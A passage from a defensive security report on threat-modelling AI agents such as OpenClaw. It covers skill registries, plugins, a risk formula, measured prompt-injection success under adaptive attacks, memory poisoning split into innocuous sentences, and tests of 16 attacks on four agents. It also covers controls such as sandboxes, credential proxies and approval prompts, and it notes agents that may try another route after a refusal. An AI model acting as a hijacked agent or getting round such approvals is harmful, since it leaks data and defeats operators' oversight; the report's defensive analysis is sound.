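Cheng, Wilson and colleagues (2020), in *Dangerous Skills Got Certified*, tested Amazon's certification process by submitting 234 Alexa skills that broke its rules, including rules on collecting personal information. Amazon certified all 234. The researchers then removed the skills so that they wouldn't affect real users.

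*Researchers Snuck 234 Policy-Flouting Alexa Skills Past Amazon*, an article on the news site Voicebot, argues that the danger may be smaller than this suggests. Amazon also checks skills after publication, especially those for children, and bad reviews or complaints can lead it to remove one. The test measured only whether certification stopped bad skills, not how long they would have lasted. But checks that depend on complaints start only after someone has used the skill, and a user may not notice that it has misused personal data.

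Amazon also had trouble checking who had published a skill and what it did once it was approved. Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues studied 90,194 skills from seven countries in *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?* (2021). A developer could publish under any name, including a well-known company's, and change the code on the server after approval (The Hacker News, *ALERT*, 2021). A skill could pass certification with harmless questions and later start asking for sensitive information, much as a remote MCP server can change after a review.

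Alexa's design limited the harm from this weak review. A malicious skill could trick people into revealing information, but it didn't run on their computers and couldn't search their files. Equally weak review would be much more dangerous for agent skills that run with the operator's permissions.

### ChatGPT plugins

In 2023, OpenAI let outside developers connect their services to ChatGPT through plugins, such as a travel plugin that could supply flight prices. Each developer described in ordinary language when and how the model should use the plugin. Plugins raised the same problems with unknown developers as app stores, and a developer's text could also direct the model.

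In *LLM Platform Security*, Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023) created one of the first security frameworks for LLM platforms with plugins. They listed ways that users, plugins and the platform could attack one another, then checked the list against real plugins. Isolating plugins from one another, as phones isolate apps, would not prevent all of these attacks, because the model could still carry data between plugins. It can do the same between an agent's connected services.

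Iqbal and colleagues found numerous plugins that could have carried out attacks from their list. They did not show that the developers intended any attack, and a plugin that collects a password may need it for a legitimate purpose. They also found that OpenAI placed only modest restrictions on plugins and had a "frail review process".

OpenAI ended support for plugins in April 2024. By then it had introduced GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that can also call outside services, and presented them as a better replacement. The closure is therefore not evidence of security problems. In October 2025, OpenAI introduced a similar feature, apps inside ChatGPT, which use MCP. The framework's central questions, about what a service can send to the model and what it receives in return, apply to any MCP server.

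### What carries over to agents

Isolation carries over best to agents, because it doesn't depend on anyone judging an add-on correctly. A sandbox without access to a folder protects that folder from malicious skills, faulty scripts and prompt injections. OpenClaw without a sandbox resembles old versions of Firefox, where anyone who took control of an extension could use the user's whole account.

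Chrome's split between an extension's content script and its core is harder to copy in an agent, because an agent usually reads web pages and chooses tool calls in one shared context. An operator can separate these two jobs, but a sandbox around the whole agent doesn't separate them. The sandbox also can't protect a mailbox that the agent has permission to read.

Permission lists carry over less well to agents. Phone permissions are useful because each covers a fairly narrow ability, so an app with camera access still can't read the contacts. Agents often have one general tool that covers almost everything, as the table shows.

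| What the operator allows | What a hijacked agent could do | What the permission itself still prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order by number | Reveal other customers' orders, if the tool doesn't check who is asking | Changing orders, reading files |
| Read pages from one website | Take in hostile text; send data to that site within a web address | Contacting other sites, reading files |
| Run Python programs | Read files, contact servers, start other programs | Very little |
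| Run shell commands | All of the above, and change the agent's own settings | Very little |

An operator might try to make the shell safer by allowing only certain commands. This works for a few simple commands, but an agent allowed to run Python can do most of what it could with the full shell. The effective limits then come from the sandbox, the network rules and the accounts the agent uses. Android's accessibility services have the same problem on a smaller scale, since one permission lets an app operate many others.

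A permission list is more useful if the operator replaces the general tool with narrow ones. For example, a retailer can give its customer-service agent a tool that looks up only the signed-in customer's orders, and a reviewer can understand that permission without guessing what the model might do with it. Making this replacement is harder for a personal agent like OpenClaw, because many people install it for varied jobs that only a general tool can do.

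## Estimating the risk and choosing controls

To decide which threat to deal with first, an operator needs a rough estimate of how likely each attack is to succeed and how much damage it would do. The same estimate helps in choosing controls, because each control changes a particular part of it.

### The chance of at least one compromise

An exposure is an occasion when an attack could succeed, such as installing a skill or reading a stranger's email. Let *q* be the chance that a single exposure leads to a compromise. The chance of getting through one exposure safely is then 1 − *q*, and the chance of getting through *n* of them is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one compromise is therefore

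1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

When *nq* is much smaller than 1, the result is close to *nq*, so doubling the exposures roughly doubles the risk. *LaCache* (2026), a study of attacks on systems that reuse a language model's earlier answers, applies the same formula to an attacker with several candidate attacks. It adds that many attempts make the attacker easier to spot.

To include the damage, the operator multiplies this chance by *L*, the loss if the agent is compromised:

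*L* × [1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ]

*L* depends on the blast radius. An agent that can read only a public calendar has a small *L*, so its operator can tolerate a fairly high *q*. An agent that can pay invoices has a larger *L*, so *q* must be much lower.

### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose each of a company's 1,000 employees installs 20 skills, picked at random from a collection like the one Liu and colleagues studied, where 157 of 98,380 skills were malicious. If every malicious skill succeeds, *q* is 0.16% and each employee has a 3.1% chance of a compromise, which means about 31 employees would be affected on average.

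The company could instead choose 20 skills centrally, have reviewers check them and give the same set to everyone. If the reviewers stop nine in ten malicious skills, the chance that one gets through falls to about 0.3%. But any malicious skill they miss would reach all 1,000 employees.

This plan combines two changes, a review and a shared set of skills. The table separates their effects.

| Arrangement | Chance for each employee | Average number affected | Likely outcome |
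|---|---|---|---|
| Own choice, no review | 3.1% | 31 | Around 31 people |
| Own choice, with review | 0.3% | 3 | A few people |
| Same skills for all, no review | 3.1% | 31 | Usually nobody, but everyone about 1 time in 32 |
| Same skills for all, with review | 0.3% | 3 | Usually nobody, but everyone about 1 time in 314 |

The review reduces the average number of people affected. Giving everyone the same skills leaves the average unchanged but replaces many small incidents with a rare large one. A company that can rebuild 31 laptops in a week may be unable to operate with 1,000 compromised at once. Giving new skills to a small group first can reduce this risk, but only if the company detects the attack before the wider release.

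The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If only half the malicious skills succeeded, the estimate without review would fall from 3.1% to 1.6%. If the review caught only one malicious skill in five, as a scanner did in one test on real attacks, the estimate with review would rise from 0.3% to 2.5%.

The formula also shows why a low success rate for injections isn't enough against a persistent attacker. If each hostile email has a 0.1% chance of hijacking the agent, the chance of at least one success is about 1% after 10 emails, 10% after 100 and 63% after 1,000.

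### How attackers break the assumptions

The formula assumes that *q* is constant and that exposures are independent. Neither assumption holds well for skills. People don't pick skills at random, so a registry's ranking is part of its security, as *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026) argues. An attacker who gets a fake skill to the top of the results raises *q* for everyone who searches for that kind of tool. Installs aren't independent either, since colleagues looking for the same tool may find the same fake.

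The share of malicious skills can also change quickly. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), Singapore's guide to deploying OpenClaw, cites a count of malicious skills on ClawHub that rose from 341 to 824 between 1 and 16 February. *SKILLLITE* (2026), citing Cisco, reports that more than 800 malicious skills made up roughly 20% of the registry. At that rate, an employee who installed 20 skills at random would have a 99% chance of getting at least one malicious one, compared with 3.1% in the worked example.

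*BrowseSafe++* (2026) lets us check the formula directly for prompt injection. The researchers attacked seven agents on 1,024 tasks each, starting with a fixed injection and revising it in response to the agent for up to 64 attempts per task. The table compares the results for four of the agents with what the formula predicts if each of 64 attempts has the first injection's success rate.

| Model | Success of the first injection | Formula's result for 64 attempts | Measured success within 64 attempts |
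|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65.23% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 32% | 78.81% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 32% | 95.41% |

The formula's figure is too low for three of the models because the attacker learned from each failure, which raised *q*. It is too high for Sonnet 5, probably because some tasks were easier to attack than others. An average of 2% can come from a few easy tasks and many in which every attempt fails. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) found a similar limit. All the attacks it tried failed in five of its 20 scenarios, so repeating those attacks could never succeed in more than 75% of scenarios.

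Wording can matter more than repetition. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), an injection that invoked the document's owner succeeded 50% of the time against a small open model, while one styled as an urgent system notice succeeded only 4% of the time. Repeated attempts were close to independent, but resending an identical prompt was somewhat less effective than the formula predicts, with an estimated 93.6% chance of success after ten attempts instead of 99.9%. An operator should therefore base *q* on the best attack found in testing, not the average of all attacks.

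*q* also depends on what the attacker wants. In the *BrowseSafe++* tests, attacks that only had to change Sonnet 5's answer succeeded on 40.57% of tasks, compared with 7.90% for attacks that had to change something in an application. A wrong answer and a wrong payment cause different losses, so each needs its own estimate.

With errors this large, the formula can't predict how many incidents a company will have. It is still useful for comparing controls if the operator tries a range of values for *q* and checks whether the best choice changes.

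### Which part of the risk a control changes

The table sorts the main controls by the part of the formula they change.

| Control | What it changes | Main cost | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist or curated registry | *q* for skills | Review time, and a wait for new tools | Company administrators or the registry's owner |
| Sender limits | *n* for direct messages | Some genuine requests don't get through | The operator or the chat platform's administrator |
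| Approval prompts | *q* for harmful actions | Delays and tired reviewers | The agent's designer or operator |
| Separate gateways | *L* | More machines and settings to maintain | The operator or hosting provider |
| Isolation | *L* | Set-up work, and less access to useful files | The agent's developer, the operator or the IT department |
| Dedicated credentials | *L* | More accounts and keys to manage | The operator and each service's administrator |
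| Outbound network limits | *L*, mainly from data theft | Tasks that need a new website fail | The IT department or hosting provider |
| Logging | *L*, if someone responds in time | Storage, reading time and more private data to protect | The operator, or the vendor of a managed agent |
| Planned rebuilds | *L*, by ending the attacker's control | Downtime and lost memory | Whoever runs the host |

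Microsoft sets out a minimum for anyone who decides to run OpenClaw:

1. Run the agent only in a dedicated virtual machine or on a separate computer.
2. Give it its own accounts and no sensitive data.
3. Check its saved instructions regularly for unexpected changes.
4. Back up its state.
5. Reinstall it regularly, and immediately if it behaves strangely.

All five limit *L*, and none makes an attack less likely to succeed. This is a sensible priority for an open deployment, because the operator can control what the agent can reach but not how many strangers write hostile text or how good they are at it. Microsoft also recommends restricting publishers and pinning versions, but lists these controls separately.

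The Five Eyes guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners sorts controls by who can apply them. Its design advice is mainly for developers, and its advice on deployment and daily operation is for vendors and operators. A company that buys a finished agent can't change how the agent separates trusted from untrusted text, so the company should ask about this before buying.

The guidance also advises companies to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to consider whether a task needs an agent. A scheduled script that copies figures between two systems, for example, can't follow an injected instruction, but a script can replace an agent only when the task has fixed steps.

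### Making attacks less likely to succeed

An allowlist can cover skills and tools as well as senders. The Five Eyes guidance recommends listing approved versions, not just names. IMDA suggests accepting skills that have public source code, a known publisher or verifiable evidence of how they were built. It treats a skill as higher risk if nobody has maintained it recently or it requests permissions beyond its stated purpose.

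Sender limits reduce how many attempts an attacker can make by messaging the agent. If the gateway accepted ten messages a day from each account, 1,000 attempts from one account would take 100 days. The limit does not affect injections in email or web pages.

Approval prompts work after someone has hijacked the agent but before it does something harmful. The Five Eyes guidance says that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. IMDA advises enforcing the decision in software outside the model, not just through the agent's instructions.

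If an agent asks a person to approve 200 tool calls a day and each takes 15 seconds, approvals take 50 minutes a day. Pirch and colleagues warn that malicious skills can exploit the resulting fatigue. It is better for the agent to ask only about actions that are hard to reverse. OpenClaw describes its command approvals as guardrails for the operator's intentions and recommends sandboxing and separate hosts where the operator needs a strong boundary.

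### Limiting the damage

A company with two departments that must not see each other's files can run a separate gateway for each, preferably on separate machines or under separate system accounts. IMDA applies the same idea to tasks. It advises against one all-powerful agent and suggests several narrow ones, such as one for scheduling and another for coding. An attacker who hijacks the scheduling agent can then access the calendar but not the code.

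Isolation limits what an agent can reach on its machine. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes several levels of isolation, and OpenClaw can already run on the system that provides them.

| Level | How it works | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Restricts the files and websites that generated code can reach | Coding agents that need quick responses |
| Session | Runs the agent under its own user account, away from the person's desktop and clipboard | Long jobs alongside a person's work |
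| Micro-VM | Uses the processor's virtualisation features for a stronger boundary; planned as of June | Sensitive data or untrusted code |
| Cloud PC | Runs the agent on a disposable machine in Microsoft's cloud | Large groups of company agents |

Developers define the restrictions, Windows enforces them, and IT departments can require them through Microsoft's management tools. Microsoft sells several of these products. Whatever the supplier, a lighter sandbox is faster and more convenient to work with but easier to escape. IMDA warns that a basic container may not be enough without other safeguards.

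Isolation is also off by default, even in OpenClaw 2.0, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), which summarizes an article in The Register. That release can keep passwords and keys in a local store, but it does not encrypt them on disk.

Dedicated credentials help because an agent with its own account has only the access that someone deliberately gave it. IMDA also recommends that the agent never hold the real keys. The agent sends each request with a placeholder, and a separate proxy swaps in the real key from a secure store. An attacker who copies the agent's files gets only the placeholder. But a hijacked agent can still send harmful requests through the proxy, so the real key should have narrow permissions and expire quickly.

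The same proxy can limit outbound traffic by checking which services the agent contacts, restricting how often it contacts them, and keeping a record. IMDA prefers this to a simple firewall list because the proxy can inspect the requests. Pirch and colleagues point out that the limits must cover every channel, including email, chat and shell commands, because an attacker will use any that is left open.

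Logs help only if the attacker can't alter them. The Five Eyes guidance recommends giving agents no write access to their logs and holding any request to delete records until a person has reviewed it. It also says that agents produce long, repetitive logs in which useful signals are hard to find. In May, OpenClaw's default log folder was a temporary one that the computer cleared at every restart, so IMDA advised operators to move it.

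IMDA applies the same principle to the off switch and the outbound limits, which belong in a system the agent can't change. Otherwise, an attacker who hijacks the agent can use it to remove the controls.

Regular checks of the agent's memory can miss an attack that is split into pieces. In IMDA's example, one planted sentence tells the agent to gather all relevant data in one place when it prepares financial reports. Another tells it to export any data gathered this way to an outside backup. Each sentence looks reasonable alone, but together they make the agent leak the data.

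A planned rebuild removes changes that the checks missed, if the backup is clean. Copying OpenClaw's workspace folder saves the agent's working state without its keys, while copying the whole OpenClaw folder saves the keys too. The full copy makes recovery easier but is itself a target for theft. OpenClaw added full backups in October, according to its *v2026.10.1* (2026). For agents in the cloud, IMDA says operators may also need to check or restore long-term memory, storage and connected services.

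### Four agents compared with operating systems

Pirch and colleagues tested how well such controls work in practice. They compared an agent to an operating system, which must stay secure even if a user runs something malicious. The model is the untrusted user, tools are the system's functions, and the runtime is the kernel, the core program that decides what each user may do. A secure runtime should therefore enforce its rules even when an attacker controls the model's output.

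They chose the most popular project in each of four groups:

- OpenClaw, which offers the most features
- IronClaw, a rewrite of the idea that puts security first
- Nanobot, which keeps its code small
- NemoClaw, NVIDIA's wrapper that runs OpenClaw inside a restricted container

The researchers ran 16 attacks on each agent, through a malicious skill or through messages from someone with access to the agent. They restored a clean virtual machine before each test and recorded the agent's actions at the operating-system level, so they didn't rely on the agent's own account. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three tries. The table shows how many succeeded.

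| Target of the attack | Attacks | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running injected commands or downloaded code | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Data of other users and skills, and the agent's memory | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Protected code, settings and secrets | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unapproved messages and web requests | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Logs and security audits | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
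| Total | 16 | 16 | 7 | 7 | 11 |

The third row is good evidence that isolation helps. All five attacks on protected code, settings and secrets worked on OpenClaw, which ran without a sandbox by default, but at most one worked on each of the others. Nanobot's sandbox is also off by default, but the researchers turned it on, as the project recommends.

A sandbox around the whole agent did little to protect its users from one another. NemoClaw kept attackers away from most of the host, but all five attacks on other users, skills and memory still worked inside its container. On all four agents, one user could read another's secrets and make the agent send messages to a stranger. Under OpenClaw's rule of one trust boundary per gateway, one user reading another's secrets isn't a flaw, so operators have to separate such users themselves.

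Part of IronClaw's better result comes from having fewer features. Four of the attacks didn't apply to it, for example because they relied on a kind of skill it doesn't support. However, people who want the missing features may choose a less secure agent.

The main tests used an open-weight model, Qwen3.5. After repeating tests with GPT-5.5, the researchers concluded that the choice of model hardly affects a substantial share of the attacks. The IronClaw results fit this conclusion well, since six of the seven successful attacks also worked with GPT-5.5. On OpenClaw, only 5 of the 16 attacks worked with GPT-5.5, so a better model clearly helped against these particular attacks. However, the researchers did not adapt the attacks to GPT-5.5, in order to limit costs. They tested the April version of OpenClaw, so some results may have changed with version 2.0.

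### Curated or open registries

A curated registry accepts a skill only after someone has reviewed it, while an open registry lets people publish first and relies on scans, reports and removals. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), the major community marketplaces require no review before publication, and curated registries exist only as additional channels.

Curation helps because an attacker can produce hundreds of skills, while each victim has to judge a skill alone, which most people can't do well. One skill may also install software through several package managers, as *Skills registry threat models* (2026) points out, so the user takes on the known risks of all of them. A trained reviewer can trace those installations once for everyone. Review can also catch a malicious skill before it harms anyone, whereas a report usually comes after someone has noticed harm. Google's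 experience with Android and Chrome suggests that review keeps out a good deal of malware, though some gets through.

Supporters of open registries can point to growth that a gatekeeper would have prevented. *SoK* (2026) reports that ClawHub grew from nothing to more than 10,700 skills within weeks. Many of those skills serve needs too small for a company to bother with. The same skill runs in different agents, as GW OSPO's *Skills are infrastructure, and a new open-source artifact class* notes, so nobody needs a particular vendor's permission to share one. A single curator could reject competitors' skills, and its mistakes could affect every user. Openness also lets outsiders find malicious skills and get them removed, as Liu and colleagues did.

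Even ClawFactory, which runs a curated registry, calls open submission the right default for growth, but it objects that most of the skills have never been vetted.

The workload is a serious problem for full curation. *After the Party* (2026) found that ClawHub's listings rose from 33,399 to 65,175 in 91 days, or about 349 a day. If each review took 15 minutes, the new listings alone would need 11 full-time reviewers, without counting updates. A large company could pay for this, but a volunteer project probably couldn't. The registry could review more quickly, but it would miss more.

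An open registry can do some of the checking and publish the results. In ClawHub's *AgoraHub* (2026), an automated audit passed a skill and warned users that their inputs would go to an outside service. According to the audit, the scanner doesn't run the skill, so a pass doesn't prove that the skill is safe.

Curation is the better choice for a company, because the company has to review only the skills its staff need. It can, for example, take 20 skills from an open registry, check them closely and block the rest. Mandatory review is harder to justify for a public registry, because there are many more skills to check and some small but useful ones would be lost. A reasonable compromise is to let anyone publish but show only reviewed skills in the default search results, so that people have to deliberately choose an unreviewed one. This would protect people who can't judge a skill themselves,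 but it would also give reviewers considerable power over which skills succeed.

### Testing the threat model

A threat model contains claims that an operator can test. If one claim is that the agent can't reach the payroll folder, someone should ask the agent to open it. IMDA calls this a negative test and recommends it because a rule in the settings may not take effect, for example due to how a container handles its network.

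Approval steps need the same testing. IMDA gives the example of telling the agent to "clean up the folder" and checking that it shows a preview and waits before deleting anything. The tester should also refuse permission and see whether the agent stops or tries another way. Long tasks need a separate test, since an approval rule that works on the first step may fail on the twentieth.

To estimate *q* for injections, the operator has to count attempts as well as successes. If *m* independent attempts all fail, the true rate is below about 3/*m*, with 95% confidence. A hundred failures therefore rule out only rates above about 3%, and ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000. The result applies only to attacks like the ones in the test.

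Against an attacker who adapts, a more useful measure is the share of scenarios in which every attempt fails. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports this share for the first *k* adaptive attempts. If 80 of 100 scenarios resist 150 attempts, the operator can use 20% as the chance of a compromise by that attacker, without using the formula.

*L* is easier to test. The operator can list everything each of the agent's credentials gives access to, then time a rebuild from a backup. If the operator expected to recover in an hour and the rebuild takes two days, the estimated loss was too low.

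### When to revise it

The Five Eyes guidance recommends evaluating agents under different conditions, including changes in their tools, models and access. The table shows which changes affect which part of the estimate.

| Change | Part affected | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool, account or permission | *L* | List what the agent can now reach |
| A new channel, public form or group of senders | *n* | Work out who can now supply text |
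| A new or updated skill | *q* | Review the new version and anything it installs or links to |
| A different model | *q* | Repeat the injection tests |
| A new version of the agent's software | Any | Compare the default settings and repeat the negative tests |
| A campaign on a registry the company uses | *q* | Pause new installations and check existing skills |
| An incident or near miss | Any | Compare what happened with what the model predicted |

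OpenClaw provides a checklist for making a gateway reachable from outside, which is one of the riskiest changes. Operators should go through it before they change remote access, message rules or a proxy. It includes steps for undoing the change.

Repeating the whole exercise for every security fix would be impractical. KTH's *AI vs package management* counts 343 published vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, an average of 2.3 a day since its launch, with no gap longer than 12 days. It is more realistic to install fixes promptly, run a short set of negative tests after each update and save the full review for the changes in the table.

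A fixed review date is also useful because some changes happen outside the company. A retailer's customers may start sending their own agents, or a supplier may change who can edit a shared document. Neither change would require the operator to install an update or approve a setting, but either could give strangers a new way to reach the agent.
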